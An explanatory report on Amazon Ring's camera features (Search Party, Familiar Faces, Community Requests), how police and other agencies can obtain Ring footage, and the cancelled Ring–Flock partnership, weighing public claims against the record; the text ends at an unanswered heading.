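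Video Search and Search Party differ mainly in whose recordings they cover. Customers who turn on Video Search use it to search their own recordings. A Search Party covers other people's recordings, and most of those people don't know the person who started it.

A neighborhood search for a red hoodie would combine Video Search's text queries with Search Party's reach. This may be the shortest route from Ring's current products to a search for people. It would match clothing and need no biometric data, so a promise to avoid human biometrics would not rule it out, although Ring's statement that Search Party does not track people might.

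### How does Familiar Faces work?

Ring's Familiar Faces feature does identify people. In October 2025, before it launched, Markey urged Amazon to abandon it. He objected that bystanders "never receive notice, let alone the opportunity to opt in or out," as quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker presses Amazon to drop facial recognition plan for Ring*. He also feared the data could become a "new pipeline" for federal surveillance.

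Ring (2025) answered on November 21 and went ahead with the launch in December. Its letter describes the feature roughly as follows:

1. Familiar Faces is off by default. An owner who turns it on sees a message explaining that it uses biometric data and that some laws may require consent.
2. When people appear on camera, the owner can tag their faces with names.
3. The system recognizes those people on later visits and sends alerts such as "Emma at Front Door" instead of "person detected."
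4. Ring keeps the data for a named face until the owner deletes it.
5. Ring removes the data for unnamed faces after 30 days.

To recognize Emma, the software also has to check other visitors' faces. EFF pointed out that those visitors could include mail carriers, political canvassers and children selling cookies. According to Ring's help page, the system adds a new face to the owner's library before anyone names it, if the person comes within range and the face is clear. The owner may get a "New Face at Front Door" alert.

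The library holds up to 50 profiles. An owner can select a profile and see every video in which the system recognized that person. This is already a search for a person, though only within one account.

According to Ring's help page, the system deletes an unnamed face if it does not recognize that face again within 30 days, so someone who comes to the door every week could remain in the library for years without a name. Earlier that November, Ring had told EFF that the limit for unnamed faces was 30 to 180 days, depending on how long the customer stored video.

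### What can bystanders do about it?

Ring does not notify bystanders itself. When Markey asked how Amazon tells people that a camera may collect their biometric data, the letter referred back to the message that owners see. The help page tells owners to notify anyone they save as a Familiar Face, but it doesn't give the same general instruction for people whose faces the system stores without a name.

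Asking each owner for deletion is especially impractical for delivery drivers. A driver may pass hundreds of Ring cameras on one route, according to Biometric Update's *Ring faces new scrutiny as lawmaker warns of biometric surveillance crisis*, and cannot know which ones use face recognition.

Even if an owner deletes someone's profile on request, the system adds that person again as a new face on their next visit if the feature is still on. *Ring faces class-action lawsuit over allegations of automatic facial recognition data storage* (TechRadar, June 2026) reports a proposed class action by a Virginia man who had visited friends and relatives with Ring cameras.

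Ring told Markey that it does not train its models on customers' biometric data, except data from people who have expressly agreed, such as beta testers. It also tests the feature on people of different genders, ethnicities, ages and appearances but does not publish the results, so outsiders can't compare it with the academic models or check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups.

The letter is vaguest about sharing biometric data with the police. It rules out doing so through NPSS, but only refers Markey to the company's law enforcement guidelines on whether Ring would provide such data in response to a legal demand. Ring's launch post, *Introducing Familiar Faces*, was more absolute, promising customers that their face data is "never shared with anyone else."

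### Did Markey summarize the letter fairly?

Mostly, but in three places his account is broader than the letter.

In February he wrote that owners may keep biometric data "indefinitely." This was true of named faces but left out the 30-day rule for unnamed ones. Ring's help page now adds that the company deletes an owner's whole library if the cameras recognize nobody in it for 180 days. One regular visitor prevents that, so a named person who never comes back can still stay in the library indefinitely.

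Markey also wrote that Amazon "required" people who wanted their biometric data deleted to ask each camera owner. The letter says people "should" contact the owner, and the reason it gives is about videos, not faceprints. Markey's reading is still reasonable, because he had asked about videos and faceprints, and Ring offered bystanders no other way to get them deleted.

Senator Markey's office made the broadest claim in a December 2025 press release, *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries*, which said Amazon had revealed that Ring's privacy protections "only apply to device owners." Amazon's letter does not contain that admission, and the deletion of unnamed faces protects bystanders too. Markey's narrower complaint, that Ring gives bystanders no notice and no choice, is well supported by the letter.

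### What would Ring have to change?

Ring could reuse most of Search Party for a search for people. The main changes would be to the matching model and the rules:

| Part | Search for a dog today | Search for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and recordings | Saved clips from outdoor cameras | No change needed |
| Network | One request covers many owners' cameras | No change needed |
| Alerts and sharing | The camera's owner sees a match first and decides | Ring could keep this or send matches straight to the searcher |
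| Detection | Finds dogs | Finds people, as Ring's person alerts already do |
| Matching | Compares dogs | Compares faces, bodies or descriptions |
| Search target | A photo in a lost-dog post | A photo or description of a person |
| Policy | Dogs only | Ring would have to decide who may search for whom |
| Consent | Camera owners can opt out | Some laws may require the consent of the people on camera |

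Critics of the Super Bowl ad argued that searching for a person instead of a dog would take a change in software configuration, not hardware, according to Biometric Update. They are right about the hardware, and Fire Watch shows that Ring can use nearly the same system to look for something else. But "configuration" suggests changing a single setting, and a face search would take more than that.

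To search a neighborhood for a person, Ring would have to compare one faceprint with faces from many accounts, which Familiar Faces does not do. Most of those owners may never have turned on face recognition, in which case Ring would first have to compute faceprints from their recordings. It would also need a model that works beyond 13 feet, or it would find only people who had walked up to a door.

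EFF asked whether the company could identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. The written answer to both questions was a single "No" (Ring, 2025), which EFF reported as Amazon's position "at least for now."

The same answers show why EFF added that qualification. Ring runs its face recognition in the cloud and stores the results there, in what it calls isolated databases. Ring's engineers set up that isolation, so they could presumably change it without modifying the doorbells. EFF also asked Ring to promise that Familiar Faces would always be off by default, but Ring replied only that customers control whether to turn it on.

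### Is the barrier technical or a matter of choice?

It depends on the search. Ring seems to need little more technical work to search for someone in known clothes over the next few hours. The research models are good at this, matching takes little computing power, and Ring already has the recordings and the network. A search by description may be even easier to add, because Ring already sells one to individual customers.

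Recognizing a stranger's face from across the street is technically difficult, so Markey's phrase "just as easily" is too strong for that case, and probably also for finding someone who has changed clothes. These difficulties would make a search unreliable, but they wouldn't prevent Ring from offering one.

Mistakes about people are also more serious. A wrong match between two dogs mostly wastes someone's time, but if a search for a burglary suspect mixes up two men in gray hoodies, a neighbor or police officer may confront the wrong man. Camera owners can often tell two dogs apart in a clear clip, but they may have more trouble with two strangers filmed from behind at night. A responsible search for people would therefore need a stricter matching threshold than a search for dogs, which means it would miss more of the people being sought.

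Ring could accept those misses, or it could limit the search to missing children or to people who had agreed in advance. These limits would be rules about how the search is used, and Ring could relax them later.

Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring patents hint at biometric surveillance capabilities* describes a patent in which doorbells with different owners each capture part of a person's face. Companies patent many things they never build, so this is weak evidence of a plan, but it shows that someone at Ring had thought about recognizing a person across several owners' cameras. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reports that Siminoff described Search Party as "first for finding dogs," which is more recent and more direct evidence.

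Ring's current position could also change. In 2020 the company surveyed beta testers about features including face recognition, then denied that the survey meant it was considering adding them, according to Biometric Update's *Ring denies considering adding object, license plate and facial recognition*. A spokesperson said Ring devices did not have these features. Five years later, Ring launched a face recognition feature called Familiar Faces.

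## What did the leaked email say about Ring's plans?

In October 2025, soon after Search Party launched, Siminoff wrote in an email to every Ring employee that the feature was "first for finding dogs" and that they could now see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods." 404 Media obtained the email and published it in February 2026, while Ring was still defending the Super Bowl ad. In the published passages, Siminoff does not name a product that searches for people.

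### What did Siminoff promise, and what did he leave out?

Siminoff wrote that Ring's recent launches represented the most innovation in the company's history. He predicted that "the foundation we created with Search Party" would become one of its most important technologies. He wrote that Ring still had a lot to do before it could eliminate crime, but for the first time it had the chance to "fully complete what we started." The Independent's *Leaked email shows Ring CEO using Charlie Kirk’s assassination to justify expansion* quotes him as saying he was excited to be "back to Day 1," Amazon's phrase for working like a start-up, and telling staff to use everything they could, "especially AI."

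The word "first" implies a second use, but this alone proves little, because Ring had already said that it planned to add cats, and it later launched Fire Watch, which looks for flames and smoke. The email's next sentence is harder to explain this way because it is about crime. Tuohy (2026), in *Ring’s AI-powered Search Party won’t stop at finding lost dogs*, pointed out that neither dogs nor wildfires cause crime. In 404 Media's podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started*, Joseph Cox, who edited the story, recalled asking whether Siminoff might have meant Fire Watch or Familiar Faces. He decided that neither was really a crime-fighting tool.

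A search for people is the most natural reading of the email, because solving a crime usually means finding a person. But a search aimed at crime could instead look for a stolen car, or for a van that several neighbors saw before a burglary.

The published passages of Siminoff's email leave out nearly everything else a plan would include, such as a timetable, any role for the police and whether camera owners would have to opt in. He could have meant "the foundation" to refer to the matching software, the network of cameras that Ring had enrolled by default, or people's willingness to respond to an alert.

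Some later accounts made the email sound more definite than it was. Siminoff wrote "You can now see a future," which expresses a hope. According to 404 Media's article, he wrote that Search Party or features like it "would be expanded" to eliminate crime, and Krishnamoorthi (2026) repeated that version in his letter to Ring. On the podcast, 404 Media's Jason Koebler went further, calling it "the stated plan." Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* was more careful, noting that an email doesn't necessarily indicate a company plan.

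The email is strong evidence of what the head of Ring wanted, since he was writing to the people who would have to build it, but much weaker evidence that anyone had started building it.

### What was in the other emails?

404 Media also obtained two earlier emails about Community Requests, the tool police use to ask camera owners for footage. In one, dated September 4, 2025, Siminoff discussed how public agencies could use the tool.

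Siminoff sent the other email after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university later that month. He wrote that the killing was sad on many levels and showed "how important the community request tool will be." He wanted Ring to become a "conduit" through which public agencies could work efficiently with its customers. He also linked to an Instagram video in which an officer said police had used doorbell footage to track the suspect.

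The Independent's headline connects Kirk's death to the expansion of Search Party, but Siminoff was writing about Community Requests. With a Community Request, the camera's owner looks through the recordings, whereas Search Party's software searches them first. Ring could combine the two by letting a police request start an AI search, but Siminoff did not propose this in any of the published passages.

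### How did Ring respond?

Ring confirmed to The Verge that Siminoff had written the Search Party email. A spokesperson told reporters that Siminoff was speaking broadly about the "long-term potential" of customer-controlled features "working together to support safer communities." The company also repeated that Search Party does not process human biometrics or track people. TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* presents this as a denial that the email described mass surveillance.

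The denial is narrower than it first appears. "No single feature is designed to 'zero out crime,'" the spokesperson said, but critics mainly feared that Ring would combine several features, and the same statement describes features working together. Ring also called Search Party "purpose-built" for finding pets, which fairly describes the current software, but it did not promise to keep it that way. The company had earlier told The Verge that Search Party was not *currently* capable of searching for people.

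Ring added that Siminoff writes such emails "knowing they may be shared externally" and that this would not be the last leak. Koebler took this to mean that Siminoff doesn't write anything to staff that he wouldn't say in public, and objected that Siminoff had not said these things publicly. Siminoff had, however, spoken publicly about the crime goal.

### Had Siminoff said the same thing in public?

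Siminoff had announced the crime goal in an interview with The Verge in October 2025, the same month as the email. The headline of The Verge's article, *Ring's CEO says his cameras can almost 'zero out crime'*, gives the deadline as "within the next 12 months." *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon's Ring*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes him as saying that "most normal, average neighborhoods" could get "very close to zero" with AI and the right amount of technology. He conceded that some crimes are impossible to stop. Pixel Envy found the claim outrageous and faulted The Verge's article.

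In November, Siminoff appeared on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, where the host, Nilay Patel, asked how more cameras and AI would reduce crime. Patel later quoted the start of Siminoff's answer, which imagined a neighborhood with unlimited resources, in *Let's talk about Ring, lost dogs, and the surveillance state*. As Tuohy summarizes it, Siminoff's idea was that AI would interpret the footage and alert people to anomalies instead of sending dozens of unimportant notifications.

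That mechanism can work without a search for a named person, but software must decide which visitors are out of place. This version of the idea has its own problems, because the older AI models that judged Ring videos in 2024 gave advice that varied with a neighborhood's racial makeup.

The deadline was loose from the start, since The Verge's description of its podcast episode *Ring's Jamie Siminoff thinks AI can reduce crime* gives it as "a year or two" and limits the claim to some neighborhoods. The twelve months following the first interview ended in October 2026. Ring does not appear to have published crime figures that would show whether any neighborhood came close.

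The goal is also much older than Search Party. When Amazon bought Ring in 2018, Siminoff said that reducing crime in neighborhoods was "at the core of everything we do," according to Engadget. In the email, he added an explicit link between that goal and the dog search.

### Do home cameras reduce crime?

The evidence that doorbell cameras prevent crime is poor, and none of it shows an effect close to the one Siminoff predicted. The best-known figures come from two pilots in which Ring supplied the cameras.

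The first took place in Wilshire Park, Los Angeles. A police captain credited the doorbells with cutting burglaries by about 55% in six months, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Video Doorbells Help Thwart Burglaries in Los Angeles Neighborhood*. About 50 homeowners took part, and Ring said none of them had reported a burglary.

Ring had chosen the neighborhood because burglaries had spiked there, so the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the area normally had 9 burglaries every six months, but by bad luck had 20 in the half-year before the pilot. Returning to 9 would be a 55% drop even if the doorbells did nothing. The 50 homes may also have avoided burglary by chance. If each home had a 1% chance of being burgled in six months, 50 homes without cameras would have about a 60% chance of having no burglaries (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

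Ring's second pilot covered two neighborhoods in Newark, New Jersey. Ring reported that burglaries from April through July 2018 were more than 50% lower than in the same months of 2017, after residents put its cameras on 11% of homes. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal differences, but not for anything else that changed between the two years.

Even if the cameras had prevented every burglary at the homes that had them, and those homes had been at average risk, burglaries would have fallen by only 11%. The rest of the drop must have had another cause. Burglars may have avoided the whole area or been less active for reasons unrelated to Ring. Comparing the area with similar neighborhoods nearby could help separate these explanations and show whether the burglaries had moved a few streets away.

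MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) analyzed the data behind Ring's claims and called the evidence "flimsy." BBC's *Video doorbells* calls it mixed. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's 2021 report is more negative and cites a follow-up study that found a much smaller drop in Los Angeles.

Research on public security cameras is much stronger. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of studies that compared areas with cameras to similar areas without them. Crime fell by about 13% on average where there were cameras. The largest reductions were in parking lots, but crime also fell in residential areas. Public cameras differ from doorbell cameras in where they point and who watches them, so the figure is only a rough guide. But a 13% reduction would leave 87 of every 100 crimes, which is far from zero.

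Piza and colleagues also found that cameras worked better when staff actively watched the screens. This gives Siminoff's idea some support, since AI could watch every camera at once. The older doorbell studies tested cameras that mostly just recorded, so they cannot rule out a larger effect from AI, but they give no reason to expect one close to 100%.

Someone would still have to act on what the AI noticed. 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg used to own a Ring camera, which recorded people taking his packages, but the police had more important things to do. He stopped using the camera and now has packages sent elsewhere. Even serious crimes recorded on video can go unsolved. Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* describes two shootings in Akron, Ohio, that Ring doorbells recorded. Police had the footage but had made no arrests when the article appeared.

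Akron also planned to give away 460 Ring doorbells in neighborhoods with high crime rates, on the condition that residents hand over video whenever police asked. About 6,800 residents were eligible. A giveaway like this would allow a much better test than Ring's pilots. The city could choose the recipients by lottery, preferably street by street, and compare crime on the chosen streets with crime on the others.

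Koebler objected that even a perfect doorbell camera would miss most kinds of crime. It would do nothing about tax fraud and little about domestic violence or murders between people who know each other. He argued that "zero out crime" really means stopping the package and car thefts that annoy homeowners. Siminoff's concession that some crimes are unstoppable answers part of this objection, but his slogan includes no such exception.

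### Would Ring search for missing people?

Siminoff told Pogue in February 2026 that he could see the sense of a similar feature for Silver Alerts, the public notices issued when an older person, often someone with dementia, goes missing. Pogue puts the number of these alerts in the United States at about 2,500 a year, or seven a day. Siminoff gave the example of Minnesota, where a person who wanders off in winter could freeze. The feature might also cover missing children. As with lost dogs, camera owners would see a possible match first and decide whether to share it.

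"But we are not at all actively working on it," he said, adding that Ring would first have to think about the unintended consequences.

Siminoff described an actual use for searching for people, so his account is better evidence than the email that Ring had thought about it. That use is also much more sympathetic than fighting crime, since finding a missing person quickly could save a life.

Anyone with a free account can start a search for a dog. If searches for missing people were just as open, an abusive husband could report his wife missing to find her after she had left him. A responsible version of such a search would need police or another trusted body to confirm each case. It would also have to scan everyone else who walked past the cameras, most of whom would never know about the search.

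Koebler guessed that Ring would start with the worst cases, such as child abductions or the aftermath of a terrorist attack, because companies like to show that their technology helped in an emergency. The American Civil Liberties Union, which Pogue quotes, worried about later uses, such as searching for people wearing T-shirts with certain political messages.

### Function creep

Critics of surveillance call this "function creep," the gradual spread of a system from its original purpose to others. It happens easily with cameras because most of the cost comes at the beginning. Once a network exists, a new use may need only different software or a change in the rules. The people who accepted the first use may have no say in the second.

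Police use Flock's license plate readers for jobs such as finding stolen cars, but a Texas officer also used them to look for a woman after her abortion. Krishnamoorthi raised that case with Ring.

Many people buy Ring cameras to catch package thieves and burglars, but The Intercept (2021) reported that Los Angeles police sought Ring footage of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. In the same article, Matthew Guariglia of EFF explained that police can keep video an owner gave them to investigate a package theft, or forward it to other agencies, without telling the owner.

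There are good reasons to expect the same of Search Party. Siminoff wrote that finding dogs came first, Ring has already used nearly the same design for wildfires, and the company has brought back police requests after dropping them.

But function creep is not inevitable. A search for people would require new matching software and a public change of policy, so it would be harder to introduce quietly than a new reason for a license plate search. The backlash to the Super Bowl ad has also made such a search riskier for Ring. And a new use is less objectionable if the company asks people first. Fire Watch at least has its own off switch, and a search for missing people could be off until each owner chose to join.

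### Has Ring extended Search Party since the email?

Ring appears to have added only one new target by December 2026, Fire Watch, which came before the leak. The company has not yet added cats or announced a search for people, vehicles or stolen property.

Ring has instead expanded who can use the dog search, first to Americans without Ring cameras and then to people in the United Kingdom. Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, warned in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026) that British community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

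On November 10, 2026, Ring announced a small drone that patrols the inside of a home and flies to the source of an alert. It costs $249.99 and starts shipping on January 27, 2027 (McNeal, 2026, *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home*). Search Party excludes indoor cameras, so under current rules the drone would not take part in a neighborhood search.

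## How can police get Ring footage, and why did the Flock deal end?

Police can ask for Ring footage publicly in the Neighbors app, demand it from Ring with a search warrant, request it from Ring in an emergency, or go to the camera's owner. They do not get footage through Search Party. Ring's planned link with Flock would have opened the public request tool to more police departments. The two companies cancelled the plan on February 12, 2026, before any Ring video had reached Flock.

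| Route | Who decides | Who finds out | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Request | The camera's owner | Neighbors users in the area | A public post and a log in Axon's system |
| Search warrant | A judge, though Ring may object | Usually the owner, beforehand | Court and company files, and totals that Ring publishes |
| Emergency request | Ring | Usually the owner, afterwards | Ring's own files |
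| Asking the owner | The camera's owner | The owner and the police | Whatever the police write down |

None of these routes includes a notice to the bystanders in the video.

### How does a Community Request work?

Ring began rolling out Community Requests on September 4, 2025, presenting them as a faster version of going door to door (Ring, 2025). An officer writes the request in Axon Evidence, Axon's online system for managing police evidence. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, the request must describe the incident, give the date and times of the footage wanted, show the area on a map, and include the investigator's contact details and an investigation code. Only local agencies, such as city and county police and fire departments, can send requests, and only for their own investigations. ICE cannot send them because it is a federal agency.

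Moderators check each request before it appears. Ring's *Community Request*, a page for public agencies, bans posts about vague "suspicious activity." A description of only a suspect's race, height, age and sex is also too general, so the officer has to add two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle. WBUR (2025) reported that Axon reviews the requests, but officers send complaints about rejected requests to Ring's moderators, so Ring evidently has some influence over the decisions too.

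Ring then alerts its users in the area, who have 60 days to respond. An owner can find relevant clips by typing a description such as "blue sedan". Pogue wrote in February that Community Requests involve no AI. That no longer seems quite right given this search, although it covers only the owner's own recordings and runs only when the owner types a description.

The investigator receives the clips the owner selects, along with the owner's home address and account email. The owner cannot take a clip back after sharing it. People who ignore the request stay anonymous, and Ring does not tell police how many cameras are in the area.

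Police cannot edit or delete a published request, which makes it harder for them to hide a careless one. The public can see what police asked for, but the clips go straight to Axon Evidence, where the department controls who can view them. The current help pages do not include the old request tool's limits on time and area.

### Why is Axon involved?

Siminoff told Pogue that Ring used to sign up each police department itself, whereas Axon already works with the departments and can vouch that a request is real. He compared the arrangement to the separation of church and state. He said no money changes hands and called it "a pro bono commitment."

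Axon may still profit indirectly, because only agencies with an Axon Evidence account can send requests, which gives departments another reason to be Axon customers. The separation is also incomplete, because Ring still publishes the requests and notifies its users.

More agencies can post on Neighbors than can ask for video. In its November 2025 letter to Markey, Ring counted 3,576 organizations on the Neighbors Public Safety Service (NPSS):

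- 2,723 police departments
- 626 fire departments
- 43 animal services
- 27 agencies dealing with homelessness, addiction, mental health and related social services
- 157 others, including neighborhood associations and theater and music organizations

Police departments made up 76% of the total, and there were no public health agencies. The letter does not include the number of police departments that also had the Axon account needed to request footage.

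Police departments have kept joining Neighbors since the Super Bowl. Police in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, were on it by August 2026, according to a local radio station's report, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (dougraflik, 2026).

Ring also told Markey that it had no mechanism for giving police access to live views, a feature EFF had warned about.

### What can police get with a warrant?

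Ring's law enforcement guidelines distinguish between "content," which includes videos, and account information, such as a customer's name, address and billing details. Police can get both with a search warrant, but only the account information with a subpoena, a legal demand that often needs no judge's approval. Ring says it objects to demands that are too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

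Owners cannot refuse a warrant served on Ring. Ring notifies them before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids notice or Ring sees a clear indication of illegal conduct involving its products. Police can also have Ring preserve the requested information for 90 days, then another 90, while they seek access to it.

Ring can hand over only video it has stored, and TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) reports that the new encryption could further limit what police get.

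The number of demands has grown quickly. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* lists 737 for 2019, not counting national security requests, and 536 of them were search warrants. Ring provided at least some information in response to 79% of the warrants and 43% of the subpoenas. Demands rose another 65% in 2021, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and more than 85% of them were search warrants.

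In the first half of 2023, Ring received over 2,000 requests and gave officials video in 40% of cases, or about 800. These figures may be unreliable because they come from Gizmode, a site that appears to republish Gizmodo's articles. If they are right, Ring was receiving requests at more than five times the 2019 rate. News outlets do not appear to have reported newer totals.

Eight hundred disclosures in six months is a small number for a company with tens of millions of cameras, but one demand can cover many recordings, and each recording can show many people.

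### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

Police can ask Ring for video without a warrant when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Federal law lets a company share video if it believes in good faith that the emergency is real, as Vantine explains in a University of Richmond law journal. Ring normally tells the owner afterwards, but might not if it thinks telling them could be dangerous or "counterproductive."

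Siminoff told Pogue that the kind of case he had in mind was "literally like a murderer in the house." Ring's guidelines are broader and cover danger to any person, so police looking for a kidnapped child could seek video from a camera whose owner had nothing to do with the case.

The only public count of these disclosures is still the 11 videos in Amazon's July 2022 letter to Markey. Amazon said Ring had made "a good-faith determination" of imminent danger each time (Fortune, 2022). The letter did not identify the videos, so nobody outside the company could check that claim. Siminoff told Pogue that such disclosures are very rare but would not give a number.

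EFF (2024) said it was "deeply skeptical" that either Ring or the police could judge what is an emergency. Eleven disclosures in half a year don't suggest that police used the exception routinely. But that figure is more than four years old, and the guidelines don't require anyone outside Ring to review its decisions. Publishing an annual count, with a short description of each type of emergency, would answer much of this objection without identifying anyone.

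### What if an officer just knocks on the door?

An owner can give police a clip directly, without using Ring's request system. The exchange may leave no public record, and Ring may never learn why the owner downloaded the video. Axon (2025) promoted Community Requests as more efficient but expected police canvassing to "always play a vital role."

Owners can ignore a notification more easily than they can refuse an officer at the door, and the officer will know who refused. In that respect, Community Requests protect owners better than the door-to-door visits they are meant to replace. But they also reach far more homes with far less work, so police have less reason to limit their requests to serious cases.

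### Did Ring videos solve the Brown University case?

Ring's main example of a successful Community Request followed the December 2025 shooting at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, in which a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people. According to Ring (2026), seven neighbors responded within hours and shared 168 videos. Ring says one video "identified a new key witness," which helped police identify the suspect's car and solve the case.

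The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) gives a different account of how investigators found the car. On December 16, three days after the shooting, an anonymous tipster pointed them to a Reddit post about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Investigators reviewed their surveillance video again and found a matching car. The next day, police released pictures of a man who had met the suspect on the street before the attack. He approached officers that evening and told them he had written the post.

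So the Reddit post gave police the lead on the car before the witness came forward. Video may have helped bring the witness in, but it may not have come from a Ring camera. The meeting took place near the Rhode Island Historical Society, which had its own cameras. AM 920 The Answer's *Neighborhood cameras capture potential shooter's route around Brown University* describes footage from the society's building in its timeline of the suspect's movements.

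Two images from a Ring camera on Manning Street did help FBI investigators estimate the suspect's height at between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 9. The driver's license of the man who had rented the Nissan listed his height as 5 feet 9.

Police may not have needed the request tool to get that video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Search for the Brown University shooter resumes* (2025) reported that officers were also going door to door for footage. Ring's figures of seven neighbors and 168 videos may well be accurate, but its claim about the car overstates the videos' role. Its statement that neighbors played a crucial role in "neutralizing the threat" is also exaggerated, since police found the suspect dead by suicide in a New Hampshire storage facility after tracing a card payment there.

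### What would the Flock link have done?

On October 16, 2025, Ring (2025) announced that it would extend Community Requests to police departments that used two Flock products, FlockOS and Flock Nova. The change would have let officers ask Ring owners for video through Flock's software instead of Axon's. Flock Safety (2025) said that residents would share footage with local agencies during active investigations. As with Axon, owners would have chosen whether to respond. Flock also promised a permanent log of officers' actions and a public record of every request, according to Security Systems News.

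The plan would not have connected Ring's cameras to Flock's license plate readers or let police search everyone's doorbell video. Critics were more worried about what officers could do with a clip once they had it. The Record reported that Nova combines license plate data with information from data brokers and public sources. An officer who has a clip of a car leaving a driveway can learn more from it if the same software shows where else the car has been.

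The reports of immigration and abortion searches in Flock's data, already in the news by October 2025, also made the partnership riskier for Ring.

### Could Ring footage reach ICE?

ICE can get Ring footage, although Ring denies giving it any. Ring spokesperson Yassi Yarger told The Verge that the company has no partnership with ICE and "does not give ICE videos, feeds, or back-end access," according to Stuff. She added that Ring would build the Flock integration for local agencies only.

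Critics reply that local agencies can pass footage on. This could happen even if Yarger's denial is completely true. Suppose a city's police ask for video of a burglary, and an owner sends a clip that also shows a neighbor leaving for work. The clip goes into the department's Axon account. If an immigration agent later asks the department for it, the police decide whether to share it, subject to any state or local limits on cooperating with ICE. Under Ring's rules, the owner cannot withdraw the video.

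This route existed before the Flock plan and is still open. Fight for the Future said in its 2026 Halloween campaign that Ring still works with Axon, which has ties to Customs and Border Protection, another federal immigration agency. Those ties do not give border agents access to Ring clips, since each police department controls its own evidence. The group's page does not cite a case in which a Ring clip reached immigration authorities through local police.

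Immigration agents could also serve Ring with a legal demand. The company's guidelines make no exception for ICE, so a valid warrant could require Ring to produce video. "No relationship" therefore means that Ring does not volunteer footage to ICE, not that it would refuse a court order.

### Why did Ring and Flock cancel the plan?

Ring announced the cancellation four days after the Super Bowl. It said a "comprehensive review" had found that the integration would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated," and that the companies had made the decision jointly. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026), published the same day, said only that the decision would let both companies best serve their customers and communities. Neither announcement gave the advertisement as a reason.

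Senator Markey's office (2026) credited the public backlash and his years of oversight with ending the Flock deal. He called the cancellation "a good first step" and again asked Amazon to end face recognition in its doorbells.

Ring's explanation could be true, since the integration still had not launched four months after the announcement, and Yarger had described Ring as still exploring it. But slow progress alone would not usually lead a company to cancel a project in the same week as a public relations crisis. Ring already had much the same arrangement with Axon, so it was giving up only a second way to offer the same thing. The backlash probably decided the timing, and may have persuaded both companies that the project was no longer worth the trouble.

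Ring kept both Search Party, which had nothing to do with Flock, and Community Requests, which it called a "core feature" in the same statement. Some coverage was unclear about this. A photo caption in Gioino (2026), *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, says that Ring "removed the software from its cameras." Flock's software was never on them. The article itself makes this fairly clear by quoting Ring's statement that the integration "was never live."

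### Did the advertisement make cities drop Flock?

It may have added to the pressure, but cities were leaving Flock before the Super Bowl, and the largest group left six months after it.

Gioino reported in March 2026 that at least 30 cities had cancelled Flock contracts since the beginning of 2025, including Eugene, Oregon; Hillsborough, North Carolina; and Santa Cruz, California. Flagstaff, Arizona, and Windsor, Connecticut, had also suspended or ended their contracts. Flagstaff's mayor cited "community outrage." Santa Cruz complained that Flock's system had let agencies outside California search the city's data in violation of state law. A Flock spokesperson told Gioino that the company had nothing to do with Ring's ad and had not known it was coming.

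The totals vary because campaigners count different things. Ban Flock Cameras, a public information project, counted 82 terminated contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026, according to Common Dreams (2026). Cancellations clearly accelerated, but without monthly figures it is unclear whether they jumped after the ad.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts suspensions and non-renewals as well as terminations. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported that by late August the tracker had recorded 214 cases since 2021, including 165 in 2026, 90 of them in August. August's total was about four times July's.

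More recent events explain the August surge better than a February commercial does. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) describes several of them:

- In Texas, a grand jury indicted a Lufkin police officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock information. Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras on August 28.
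- Florida's transportation department banned license plate readers from state highways on August 31, days after Governor Ron DeSantis attacked them as a threat to privacy. Several sheriffs ended their Flock contracts.
- Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew their contract because of a dispute over who owned the data. An audit had found that officers investigated 161 car owners in two months after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The department was still negotiating with Flock in September.
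- Atlanta's mayor ordered a 30-day review after reports that police had abused the system, including eight officers in DeKalb County.

Opposition to Flock has been more clearly bipartisan than the political reaction to Ring's ad. Abbott and DeSantis are Republicans. In Arizona, a left-leaning city and a right-leaning city ended their contracts on the same day in August, according to Gioino (2026), *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than 55 localities that had left Flock within a year over concerns about federal immigration officials' access to the data.

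The ad probably introduced many people to Flock's name, because the cancelled partnership was in the news that week. But none of the officials quoted in these reports cited the ad as a reason for ending a contract.

Flock says it is still growing, with about ten new city partnerships in 2026 for every one that was not renewed. If that ratio applied to the 165 departures Secure Justice counted, Flock would have signed up about 1,650 cities in eight months, a third of the roughly 5,000 communities it says use its products. Flock is more likely counting departures narrowly, perhaps by leaving out contracts that cities ended early or suspended.

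## How did the FBI recover Nancy Guthrie's doorbell video?

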